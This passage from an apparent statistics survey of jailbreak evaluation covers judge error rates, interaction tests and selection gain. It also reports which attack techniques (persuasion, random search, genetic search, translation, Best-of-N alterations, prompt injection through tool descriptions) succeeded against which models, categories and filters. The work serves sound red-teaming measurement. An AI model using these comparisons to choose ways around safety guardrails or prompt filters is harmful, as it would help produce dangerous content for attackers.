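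The judge's errors must therefore vary with the conditions. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may differ across attacks, hazards and systems. They estimated the error rates from 859 human-labelled responses from only 15 requests and ten attacks. That sample evidently contained more hard-to-judge responses than the main test did. It is also too small to show where the errors fall, because spreading it evenly over eleven hazards and ten attacks would give about eight labels per cell. It includes no responses to two of the benchmark's attacks.

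Scoring errors distort the comparison less if their rates are the same in every cell. With the MLCommons rates, every difference between cells would shrink to 45.7% of its true size, so a 20-point interaction would appear as about 9 points. Constant error rates cannot change the ranking of techniques or create an interaction in percentage points. They can create an interaction in log-odds, because false alarms shrink log-odds differences between low success rates more than between high ones.

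Errors that vary from cell to cell are more dangerous. In the first invented grid from the opening section, role-play led encoding by 20 points on both objectives. In the second, it led by 30 points on fraud and 10 on weapons. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses in every cell, but its false-alarm rate is 10% in three cells and 40% for role-play on weapons, where it flags frightening but useless stories as harmful.

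| | True lead on fraud | True lead on weapons | Scored lead on fraud | Scored lead on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with no interaction | 20 points | 20 points | 16 points | 31 points |
| Grid with a 20-point interaction | 30 points | 10 points | 24 points | 24.5 points |

The same judge creates a 15-point interaction in one grid and hides almost all of a 20-point interaction in the other. A judge can also create an interaction when its false-alarm rate for one technique is the same on every objective, because false alarms add more where harmful responses are rarer. If role-play had a 40% false-alarm rate on fraud as well, its scored leads in the grid with no interaction would be 25 and 31 points.

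False alarms become a bigger problem when a request counts as a success if any one of many attempts succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent attempts each. They also asked Llama 2 to answer the 50 plain requests 100 times each. Keyword matching counted at least one success for every request, while the StrongREJECT judge did so for half of them. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

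### Evidence that errors differ between conditions

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured the problem directly, though not for jailbreaks. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under prompts that ranged from neutral to insistent. An automated pipeline flagged unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Each kind had only 48 responses, so chance could explain that range.

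Crayton's comparison of matched cases is stronger evidence. The pipeline and a separate rater scored the same 300 pairs of model and question. By the pipeline's scores, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. By the rater's scores, the rise was 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The 7-point difference between the two estimates had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8 points. The rater was another language model, so this difference doesn't measure the pipeline's error against human labels.

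*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) compared four judges' verdicts on jailbreak responses with 6,642 human labels. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the category of harm. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. These accuracies are probably lower than they would be across a whole grid, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals.

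*GuidedBench* shows that the choice of judge changes how important the objective appears. Huang and colleagues divided the variance in scores among the target model, the topic of the request and everything else. Topic explained 14.3% of the variance with their checklists, 8.6% with HarmBench's instructions, 6.3% with StrongREJECT's and 1.9% with keyword matching, which would make the objective seem hardly to matter.

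These shares do not measure an interaction, because the statistical model had no term for pairs of technique and topic. Even the 14.3% calls for caution, because the six topics with six questions or fewer averaged 4% to 8%, while the five with sixteen or more averaged 17% to 30%. This pattern is so neat that it may mean something other than the guardrails contributed to the differences between topics. Some checklists may also be harder to satisfy than others.

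The variation in each technique's scores across topics gives a closer clue to interaction. Huang and colleagues measured it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For a technique that alters the model's internal activations, it was 0.56 with the checklists and 0.09 with StrongREJECT. For a technique based on prompt templates, it was 0.40 with the checklists and 0.36 with StrongREJECT. The activation technique therefore looks more dependent on topic than the template technique when scored with the checklists, but much less dependent when scored with StrongREJECT. A ceiling effect probably explains part of this difference, because the activation technique averaged about 88% on StrongREJECT, which left little room for topics to differ, compared with about 28% on the checklists.

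### Checking an interaction against human labels

Testers should start by writing down what counts as success for each objective and labelling some responses by hand in every region of the grid. A region might be a family of techniques paired with a type of harm, such as encoding techniques paired with requests for instructions. The labels should distinguish refusals, misunderstandings, useless compliance and success. Where possible, labellers should not know the technique or the judge's verdict.

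The sample must include responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise testers cannot estimate how much harm the judge missed. Testers can label additional difficult cases to find weaknesses, but they should estimate error rates from a random sample or weight the results to match the full grid. They should also report errors for each region of the grid. Two experts who labelled 700 *GuidedBench* responses agreed with the checklist judge on 97% and 95% of them, but the judge could still be unreliable in one cell without much effect on those overall figures.

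With error rates for a cell, testers can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful responses caught − false-alarm rate)

The formula works only if the error rates match those in the cell. Applying the overall MLCommons error rates to its 18.65% rate under attack gives (0.1865 − 0.379) / 0.457, or about −42%, which is impossible because a rate can't be negative.

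Estimating a judge's error rates well enough for each cell takes many human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that catches 90% of positive cases, has a 30% false-alarm rate and flags 30% of a very large test. It takes about 200 human labels to make the 95% interval for the true rate less than 10 points wide, or roughly 5 points each way. Four such cells would need 800 labels, and their difference of differences would still be uncertain by about 10 points each way. An eleven-by-eleven grid would need more than 24,000 labels.

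It is therefore better to concentrate human labels on the cells where an interaction seems to appear. For a two-by-two comparison, testers can label the same requests under both techniques and calculate the interaction separately from the human labels and the judge's. The difference estimates how much of the interaction the judge created or hid. Crayton's results favour this approach. Correcting one comparison with error rates from 48 labels per prompt type gave an interval of −15 to +20 points, while rating all 300 matched pairs gave an interval of 2 to 12 points.

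Testers should then repeat the analysis on the same saved responses with a second judge of a different type that played no part in writing the attacks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A trained classifier caught 97% of harmful responses, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. The other three judges, small language models with written instructions, were usually right when they flagged a response but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If an interaction appears under both types of judge, it is less likely to be caused by a weakness peculiar to one type.

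Judges can agree and still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. Testers should hand-label a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they differ. If the interaction appears under only one judge and the human labels cannot show which judge is right, testers should report both results and say that the question is unresolved.

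## Testing for an interaction, with a worked example

Once every response is labeled, the evaluator has a list of successes and failures, each with a known technique, objective category and request. To test for an interaction, statisticians usually fit two logistic models to this list, one that assumes separability and one that allows an interaction, and check how much better the second fits.

### Comparing two logistic models

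The fuller of the two models is:

log-odds of success = intercept + technique + objective + technique-by-objective + request + rater

For example, all role-play prompts have the same technique term, and all fraud prompts have the same objective term. The technique-by-objective term is a further adjustment for each cell. If technique and objective are separable on the log-odds scale, every adjustment is zero.

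The request and rater terms are random effects. Some requests succeed more easily than others in the same category, and some raters more readily rate responses as harmful. The logistic model gives each request and each rater an offset, assumes that the offsets follow a bell curve around zero, and estimates its width. This keeps the model from treating several rewordings of one request as independent evidence. If a single automated judge scores every response, the model has no rater term.

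Giving each request one offset assumes that an easy request is equally easy under every technique. This is often wrong, because a particular fraud request may happen to suit role-play. If each prompt has several raters or repeated attempts, the evaluator should add an offset for each pairing of request and technique. Otherwise, nine raters who agree that one role-play prompt worked will count as nine separate observations about role-play and fraud.

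Suppose each cell of a two-by-two grid has 60 independent requests, and the results match the second invented grid from the opening section. Role-play succeeds on 75% of fraud requests and 45% of weapons requests, while encoding succeeds on 45% of fraud requests and 35% of weapons requests. The best-fitting separable model predicts exactly the first invented grid. The improvement from adding an interaction term is measured as twice the rise in log-likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability of the observed results under the fitted model. Here the improvement is 2.6, below the 3.84 that one extra term must exceed to be significant at the 5% level. If there were no interaction, chance would produce an improvement of 2.6 or more about one time in ten.

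The crossover grid has the same averages, so the separable model makes the same predictions, but the improvement is 44.2. If the 60 prompts in each cell were 20 rewordings of each of three requests, dividing by the design effect of 10.5 would reduce 44.2 to about 4.2, which is barely significant. The request offsets make this kind of correction using the variation in the data.

A non-significant result does not establish separability. In the second grid, role-play's odds of success are 3.7 times those of encoding on fraud and 1.5 times on weapons. The first ratio is 2.4 times the second, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 7. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no interaction, and values that would mean a very large one, so the evaluator should report the interval as well as the test.

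An eleven-by-eleven grid has 100 interaction terms, so the improvement must exceed 124. With so many cells, the test can easily miss one strong exception. An evaluator who expects a particular exception, perhaps because a filter covers only biology, should write down that comparison in advance and test it separately. It also helps to hold out whole requests, rather than single responses, and check how well both models predict the results. Interaction terms will improve those predictions if they reflect the guardrail and not just the sample.

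### Why sparse cells need shrinkage

Each interaction term depends heavily on a single cell. If no attempt in that cell succeeds, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity, and the interaction looks enormous however few attempts there were. This happened in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), which tested image-based attacks. Its logistic model included an interaction between image type and target model, with an offset for each prompt. One contrast for Claude was large because none of the attacks in the "noise" condition succeeded. The paper therefore treats that contrast as descriptive and relies mainly on paired comparisons within prompts.

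The usual remedy is to make the interaction terms random effects too. The logistic model assumes that the cell adjustments follow a bell curve around zero, estimates the curve's standard deviation (τ), and pulls each adjustment towards zero according to its standard error (SE):

share of the adjustment kept = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

If τ is 0.5, a raw adjustment of 1.5 shrinks to 0.3 when its standard error is 1.0, but only to about 1.1 when its standard error is 0.3. τ also summarizes how far the grid departs from separability. For cells near 50% success, a τ of 0.2 means typical departures of about 5 percentage points, and a τ of 1 means about 23.

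Shrinkage pulls every cell towards separability, so a pairing that the guardrail handles badly can look ordinary if it has only a few requests. Evaluators should print the raw counts beside the shrunken estimates and write more requests for any severe category where the two conflict.

### The MLCommons results on two scales

MLCommons published rates for each hazard with and without attack, averaged over the eight language models and eleven attacks it tested. The last column gives the odds ratio, which is the odds of a harmful response under attack divided by the odds for plain requests.

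| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 | 5.7 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 | 3.2 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 | 2.6 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 | 2.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 | 1.9 |
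| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 | 1.8 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 | 1.3 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 | 1.2 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 | 1.2 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.84 |

Some comparisons depend on whether the effect is measured in points or as an odds ratio. Attacks added about 9.6 points for both child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes, but the odds ratio is higher for child sexual exploitation because its baseline was lower. Non-violent crimes had a larger increase in points than child sexual exploitation but a smaller odds ratio.

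The differences between hazards persist when the rises are measured in log-odds, a scale with no ceiling. This check is needed because, as Maple and colleagues warn, hazards with a high baseline have less room to rise in percentage points, which might explain the differences. The rise for violent crimes is 3.7 times the rise for hate in percentage points and about ten times in log-odds.

A change of scale can remove some interactions, but not one in which attacks raise the success rate for one objective and lower it for another. Sexual content appears to be such a case, because its success rate fell under attack. However, the fall may be due to chance. The baseline is 39 of 192 responses, which has a standard error of about 3 percentage points even if the responses were independent.

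The baseline for violent crimes is only 3 harmful responses out of 192. With two harmful responses, the odds ratio would have been 19, and with four it would have been 9.4. The 95% interval for the baseline is roughly 0.5% to 4.5%, which allows an odds ratio from about 4 to 38. The same calculation for hate gives an odds ratio from 0.9 to 1.9, so the two hazards still seem to differ. The real intervals are wider because each set of 192 responses comes from only 24 requests. Judge errors may also differ between hazards.

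MLCommons screened its requests on twelve models and kept only those that had drawn a harmful response from at least two. Among these, it favoured the requests that the most models had answered safely. Every violent-crime request had therefore drawn harmful responses from at least a sixth of the screening models, yet only 1.56% of the benchmark's baseline responses were harmful. Both the baseline and the odds ratio depend heavily on which language models the tester uses.

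Pooling the models also hides a difference between them. Attacks lowered the overall rate of harmful responses from Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, but raised it by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models. A full analysis would therefore include the language model as another factor.

The table also compares only attack with no attack. The results by attack category compare techniques, but only averaged over hazards. Role-play and templates succeeded most often (35.7%), followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format (32.8%). Encoding, direct override and two kinds of small textual change all succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, not far above the 11.08% for plain requests. Maple and colleagues caution that the rate for encoding may be low because some models could not decode the request, not because they refused it.

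We can use these averages to calculate what a separable model would predict for the unpublished cells. For role-play on violent crimes, adding effects in percentage points gives 35.7 + 16.67 − 18.65 = 33.7%, and adding them in log-odds gives 32.6%. The percentage-point predictions for role-play range only from 32% for child sexual exploitation to 40% for intellectual property. An actual rate of 10% or 60% in one of these cells would suggest a strong interaction, and MLCommons has the data to check.

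### How technique effects changed between English and Spanish

The bilingual study by Ford and colleagues is a good model for testing whether a technique's effect depends on another factor, here the language of the prompt. They sent the 363 scenarios from Van Doren and Ford's experiment, in English and Mexican Spanish, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5, giving 52,272 ratings. Any rating above 1 counted as a success.

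Their logistic model includes interactions of language with technique, with harm category and with how the prompt uses its image. It also has an offset for each scenario and each rater. The table below gives each technique's odds of success relative to those of adding distracting noise.

| Technique | English | Spanish | Spanish ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Response priming | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
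| Strategic framing (persuasion) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Refusal suppression | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

All five intervals for the last column lie below 1, so the effect of technique depended on language. The last column measures each technique against noise, so its low values could arise because noise became more effective in Spanish. They don't establish Ford and colleagues' conclusion that all five techniques were less effective in Spanish, although overall success did fall from 27.8% to 22.6%. The other techniques changed much less relative to each other. For example, role-play's odds relative to refusal suppression went from 2.5 to 1.9. Much of the interaction is therefore a contrast between noise, which only 33 scenarios used, and the other techniques. Comparing each technique with the average of all techniques would make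 this easier to see.

The techniques do not clearly cross over between English and Spanish. In both languages, role-play ranks first of the six and telling the model to ignore its instructions ranks last. Refusal suppression and noise swap places, but the difference between them is not clear in either language. The models do cross over, since attacks succeeded more often on Pixtral Large than on Qwen Omni in English (50.5% vs. 31.2%) but less often in Spanish (32.0% vs. 35.6%).

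The comparison between techniques is much less precise than the comparison between languages, because every scenario appears in both languages but different techniques appear in different scenarios. Scenarios vary widely in difficulty, and one that is a standard deviation easier than average has 5.7 times the odds of success. The 95% interval for role-play's odds relative to noise in English runs from 1.5 to 6.0, while the interval for role-play's odds ratio between languages, 0.45, runs only from 0.36 to 0.56.

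Even so, this interval is probably too narrow. The logistic model has an offset for each scenario but none for each response, so it treats nine ratings of one response as more independent than they are. It also has no offset for how translation affects each scenario. Different people rated the responses in the two languages, too. If the Spanish panel was more lenient only about fiction, role-play would look weaker in Spanish, whereas a panel that was equally strict about everything would not create an interaction in log-odds.

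Ford and colleagues describe no technique-by-category term in their methods and report no results for technique-category pairs in their appendix. Van Doren and Ford left the term out of the earlier analysis, and so did *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which fits a similar logistic model to eight model releases. Ford and colleagues found no clear difference in attack success between their three harm categories, but this does not rule out an interaction, because a category could be more vulnerable than the others to one technique and less vulnerable to another, leaving the category averages similar.

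Their ratings and code are public, so anyone could add the missing interaction term. With six techniques and three categories, it would add ten parameters to the model. Some combinations of technique and category have very few scenarios, so their estimates would need shrinkage. Because the red-teamers chose the technique for each scenario, an apparent interaction could also reflect their choices.

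### Selection gain

A statistically clear interaction may still make little difference to an attacker. A more practical question is how much an attacker gains by choosing the best technique for each objective instead of using one technique for everything. This selection gain is:

selection gain = average success with the best technique for each objective − average success with the best single technique

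In the invented crossover grid, role-play is best for fraud (90%) and encoding is best for weapons (50%), so using the best technique for each objective averages 70%. Role-play, the best single technique, averages 60% across both, so the selection gain is 10 points. In the other two invented grids, role-play is best for both objectives, so the gain is zero, even though one of them has a 20-point interaction. Selection gain therefore detects only interactions that change which technique is best.

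Luck inflates selection gain unless evaluators measure it on fresh data. Suppose eleven techniques each succeed 30% of the time in all eleven categories, and the evaluator tries each technique on 24 independent requests per category. The top technique in a category will score nearly 45% on average. The top technique overall will score about 34.5%, because its score covers 264 requests. The measured selection gain will be about 10 points, although the true gain is zero.

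*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tried three templates for an automated attack on 100 requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests after three rounds of refinement. At least one template succeeded on 88% of requests. An attacker who chose the right template for each request would therefore gain 19 points over the best single template, but would have to know the results in advance.

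If the three templates had succeeded independently at random, at least one would have worked on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93% of requests. After a single round, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one worked on 48%, compared with the 49% expected if they were independent. The researchers take the results to show that the templates suit different requests, but luck across repeated attempts could also explain them. Running the best template three times would be a fairer comparison. The 88% is still a useful measure of exposure to an attacker who can try all three templates.

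Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, applied nine fixed techniques to 100 requests and sampled many responses to each prompt. For each request, they used some of the responses to choose the most successful technique and others to measure its success rate. On Gemma 4 31B, the chosen techniques had an average success rate of 88.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best single technique. Success here includes attempts to comply that are too poor to be useful. Choosing and measuring on the same responses gave 88.4%, so luck contributed very little.

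This gain of 25 points is good evidence that the best technique differs between individual requests. But the test used new responses to the same requests, so, as Zhou and Wang acknowledge, it does not show whether a choice would work on unseen requests. To measure selection gain by objective category, an evaluator must choose the technique using some requests in a category, such as fraud, and test it on others in that category.

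In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied a related setting, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. They placed identical instructions in either a tool's output or its description, and tested 13 language models on four groups of tasks. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

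For each model, Sakib and colleagues used three groups of tasks to find the more dangerous placement and tested that choice on the fourth. Attacks succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they always placed the attack in the tool's output and 46.5% when they chose the placement with hindsight. About 72% of the hindsight gain therefore carried over to new tasks. The comparison is with the conventional placement, which is not necessarily the best single one, so this is not quite a selection gain. Much of the hindsight gain came from two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

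A technique's settings can matter as much as the technique itself. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also tested an encoding technique with 36 combinations of settings. Against Mistral-7B, success rates ranged from 0% to 81% and averaged 16%, and all 100 requests succeeded under at least one combination. The combination that reached 81% on Mistral-7B reached only 1% on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recommend reporting results for every combination, the share of requests that succeed under at least one combination, and the gap between the best and average success rates.

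Testing one setting per technique can therefore produce a misleading interaction if that setting suits one objective. Evaluators who have tested several settings can add offsets to the logistic model for each setting and for each pairing of setting and objective.

### Describing an interaction with fewer numbers

Most grids have too little data to estimate 100 separate interaction terms. A low-rank model assumes that a few underlying traits produce all of them. In the simplest version, each technique and each objective has a score, and the interaction in a cell is the product of the two:

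technique-by-objective term = technique score × objective score

For an eleven-by-eleven grid, this rank-one model needs only 19 numbers for the interaction. It would suit a guardrail with an extra filter for biology, because techniques that evade the filter would score differently from those that do not, and biology would score differently from the other categories. If another part of the guardrail treated sexual content differently, the evaluator could add a second product. The model does not simplify a two-by-two grid, where the interaction is already a single number.

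Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, uses a similar product. Applied to AI safety, it treats language models as the people taking the exam, requests as the questions and safe responses as correct answers. The version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) use in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is:

log-odds of a safe response = discrimination × (model's safety level − request's difficulty)

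Discrimination measures how sharply a request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. If every request has the same discrimination, the model and request effects add in log-odds. If discrimination varies across requests, the formula also contains a rank-one interaction between model and request.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two versions using responses from up to 192 language models to the 5,255 requests in eight safety benchmarks. They rejected equal discrimination on all eight. A single overall safety level was also inadequate. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' safety levels across benchmarks, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

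The same study shows why these models need shrinkage. The researchers split the language models in half, identified the 25 requests that discriminated most among the first half, and checked them on the second. Without shrinkage, those requests kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. With shrinkage, they kept 68% and 76%.

Item response theory can also reveal differences that raw scores compress. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of 1,000 requests on which 67 of 77 language models scored above 95%. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to about 43 unsafe responses and 1, and the estimated safety levels differed by nearly five standard units. Raw scores also compress differences in attack grids with low success rates, though estimates near 0% or 100% depend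 on very few responses.

Neither study crosses attack techniques with objectives, so their results do not show whether technique and objective interact. An evaluator could adapt the method by treating each pairing of a request with a technique as a separate question, and dividing its difficulty into effects for the technique, the objective, their interaction and the individual request. Letting discrimination vary between questions would then help to distinguish techniques that work on most language models from those that work only on weakly guarded ones.

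## What published comparisons show

Testing for an interaction requires results for each pairing of technique and objective, but most of the studies described so far publish only averages. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 report results for each pairing. The language models they tested are now old, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to current guardrails, but the results can still show whether techniques keep their ranking from one objective to the next. Three other studies provide indirect evidence by comparing language models, system prompts, and random alterations of a prompt.

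### Forty kinds of persuasion

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 with 40 persuasion techniques, each applied to 14 categories of objective from OpenAI's usage policies. Each category had three requests, and each request had 20 versions per technique, which makes 60 prompts for each combination of technique and category, and 33,600 in all. GPT-4 scored every response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

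GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but persuasion had some success in every category. It worked best on fraud and illegal activity and less well on hate, harassment and violence. Logical appeal and endorsement by an authority were among the strongest techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Threats generally did worse.

Zeng and colleagues also noticed that techniques and categories interacted. Logical appeal worked very well for the unauthorized practice of law but less well for political campaigning, while the reverse was true of negative emotional appeal. They concluded that a developer can't remove the risk just by blocking certain persuasion techniques.

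If these differences are real, they are an interaction on any scale that preserves the order of success rates, such as log-odds, because the two techniques rank the categories in opposite orders. They are not necessarily a crossover, in which the better technique depends on the category. Suppose logical appeal succeeded on 60% of the legal prompts and 30% of the political ones, while emotional appeal succeeded on 15% and 25%. These invented rates fit the description, but logical appeal is better for both categories. In their discussion, Zeng and colleagues compare each technique across the two categories, not the two techniques within each category.

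Three requests per category are too few to establish even the interaction. By the planning figures given earlier, a difference of differences based on the same three requests would have to exceed about 56 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The requests within a category can also be very different, as with those for illegal activity, which concerned drug smuggling, patent theft and organ sales.

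The researchers could also have picked many other examples. A grid of this size contains 780 pairs of techniques and 91 pairs of categories, which combine into 70,980 two-by-two comparisons, and some would show striking reversals by chance.

The whole grid could test for an interaction better than any four of its cells. If technique and objective interact, the same techniques should work on two requests from the same category more often than on two from different categories. The 42 requests form 42 pairs within categories and 819 pairs across them. An analyst could compare the two sets of pairs, then shuffle the requests among the categories many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. Zeng and colleagues share their data with researchers who apply for it.

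Even a clear result would have applied only to GPT-3.5. In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues ran through all 40 techniques up to three times for each of 50 requests. At least one attempt succeeded for 88% of the requests against GPT-4, and for none against two early Claude models. Franco's test of Claude Fable 5.1 showed that persuasion still works unevenly on newer models.

### Seventeen attacks and sixteen categories

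*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, is a broader comparison. It tested 17 attacks on nine language models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, using ten requests in each of 16 categories. GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that many of the 160 requests were borderline or harmless.

Attacks with higher average success rates also tended to rank higher in individual categories. The strongest attack, which used an automated random search to find text to add to a fixed template, had an average success rate of 87% and came first in most categories.

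Some of this stability comes from success rates that are near 100% or at zero. Random search succeeded on practically every request against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, so no other attack could overtake it on any objective. Three hand-written templates popular online never succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in any category. Neither result shows how the techniques would rank if their success rates had room to differ.

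The automated attacks sometimes succeeded against Llama 3.1, and their ranking depended on the type of request. Chu and colleagues point to terrorist content, where random search never succeeded but translation into a language rare in training data succeeded 40% of the time. For requests that could damage someone's well-being, random search succeeded every time and translation 33% of the time. With only ten requests per category, a gap between 0% and 40% could be due to chance.

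The table below averages the published rates for Llama 3.1 over two groups of categories, because pooling makes the comparison more reliable. The well-guarded group is the seven categories where plain requests succeeded least often across the nine models (3% to 15%), such as terrorist content, physical harm and malicious software. The weakly guarded group is the six where they succeeded most often (78% to 94%), such as political activities, adult content and impersonation. Genetic search is an automated attack that repeatedly mutates and recombines hand-written prompts.

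| | Well-guarded categories | Weakly guarded categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3% | 85% |
| Random search | 13% | 97% |
| Genetic search | 31% | 79% |
| Translation | 20% | 26% |

Random search and genetic search were the two most successful attacks on Llama 3.1 overall, at 55% and 50%. Random search trails genetic search by 18 points in the well-guarded categories and leads it by 18 in the weakly guarded ones. The gap between them shifts by about 37 points, with a standard error of about 9 if the 130 requests are independent. This crossover is too large to attribute to chance in a comparison planned in advance.

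Genetic search and translation also interact, but their ranking stays the same. Genetic search leads translation by 11 points in the first column and by 52 in the second.

These comparisons come from inspecting finished results, so they need to be confirmed with new requests and other models. The weakly guarded column is also a poor measure of guardrails, because Llama 3.1 complied with 85% of those requests when asked plainly. Translation probably did badly there because a small model struggled with the language, not because it refused. Translation is a fixed procedure, while both searches could revise each prompt up to 50 times.

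Random search ranked first overall largely because of requests that the models would have answered without an attack. In the seven well-guarded categories, it ranked tenth of the 17 attacks. A team that used the overall ranking to choose its first attack would have picked one that rarely worked in those categories. Chu and colleagues suggest that the most serious categories may have extra protection triggered by particular English phrases, which random search leaves in the prompt and translation removes.

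The effect of using an attack instead of a plain request also depends on the objective. Averaged over all nine models, attacks raised the success rate for illegal activities from 3% to 42% but lowered it for impersonation from 88% to 64%. The rate rose in ten categories and fell in the six weakly guarded ones. If plain requests count as a technique, this is another crossover. It may reflect the choice of requests more than the guardrails, since an attack can make a borderline request look more suspicious.

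The ranking also depends on the language model. A hand-written template had a 99% success rate on Vicuna, compared with 18% for translation, but on Llama 3.1 the template's rate was 0% and translation's was 21%. Filters can also reverse the ranking. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that screens prompts, cut the average success rate of random search from 87% to 0% but only lowered translation's from 30% to 29%. A filter that flags improbable text cut translation to 4% and left random search at 87%. Chu and colleagues did not break the filter results down by objective in this comparison, so the results show only an interaction between technique and guardrail.

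### Ten attacks with more requests

The third grid has fewer attacks and far more requests. In *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried ten attacks on 13 language models, using 1,525 requests across 12 types of harm, with 50 to 325 requests per type. They chose their automated judge after comparing six that earlier studies had used.

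In one published heatmap of attacks by harm type, the two factors seem to interact fairly little. Two attacks, one using ciphers and one showing the model examples of compliance, did badly for every harm type and averaged about 1% success. Attacks that automatically refine their prompts did relatively well across all types, and the best averaged 29%. This is some evidence for a stable ranking, but mainly at the top and bottom. A technique that almost never works will rank last or nearly last for every objective, even if the order of the others changes.

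Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for plain requests as Chu and colleagues did.

| Harm type | Plain requests | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| Leaking personal information | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Assisting illegal activities | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Disinformation campaigns | 36.2% | 22.3% |
| Adult content | 38.6% | 20.7% |

The two attacks that failed everywhere lower the figures in the right-hand column, but leaving them out would raise the figure for adult content only to about 26%, assuming all ten attacks count equally. MLCommons later found that attacks reduced the success rate for sexual content too. Across three separate sets of requests, then, attacks helped most where plain requests seldom worked and sometimes reduced success where plain requests often worked.

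Rankings of techniques are less consistent across these studies. Chu and colleagues found that translation succeeded 76% of the time against GPT-4 and 18% against Vicuna 7B. Chen and colleagues, using different languages and a different GPT-4 version, reported 0% against GPT-4 and 30% against Vicuna. Both attribute their GPT-4 results to the model's ability to read rare languages. Chu and colleagues think this ability exposes the model to more attacks, while Chen and colleagues think it makes the model easier to train to refuse.

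The judges may account for part of the disagreement, because translation's success rate also depended heavily on the scoring method in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't compare a technique's success rate on one objective in one study with its rate on another objective in a second study and treat the difference as an interaction.

With this many requests, Chen and colleagues' data could support a much stronger test than the other two grids can, provided the analysis includes the language model as a factor.

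### When the technique has nothing to do with meaning

A technique's effect might not depend on the objective if the technique works regardless of what the request means. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested one that repeats a request with random alterations, such as changes to capitalization in text or to speed or pitch in recorded speech, until the model gives a harmful response. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 78% of 159 text requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers read every response that the automated judge had flagged as a possible success.

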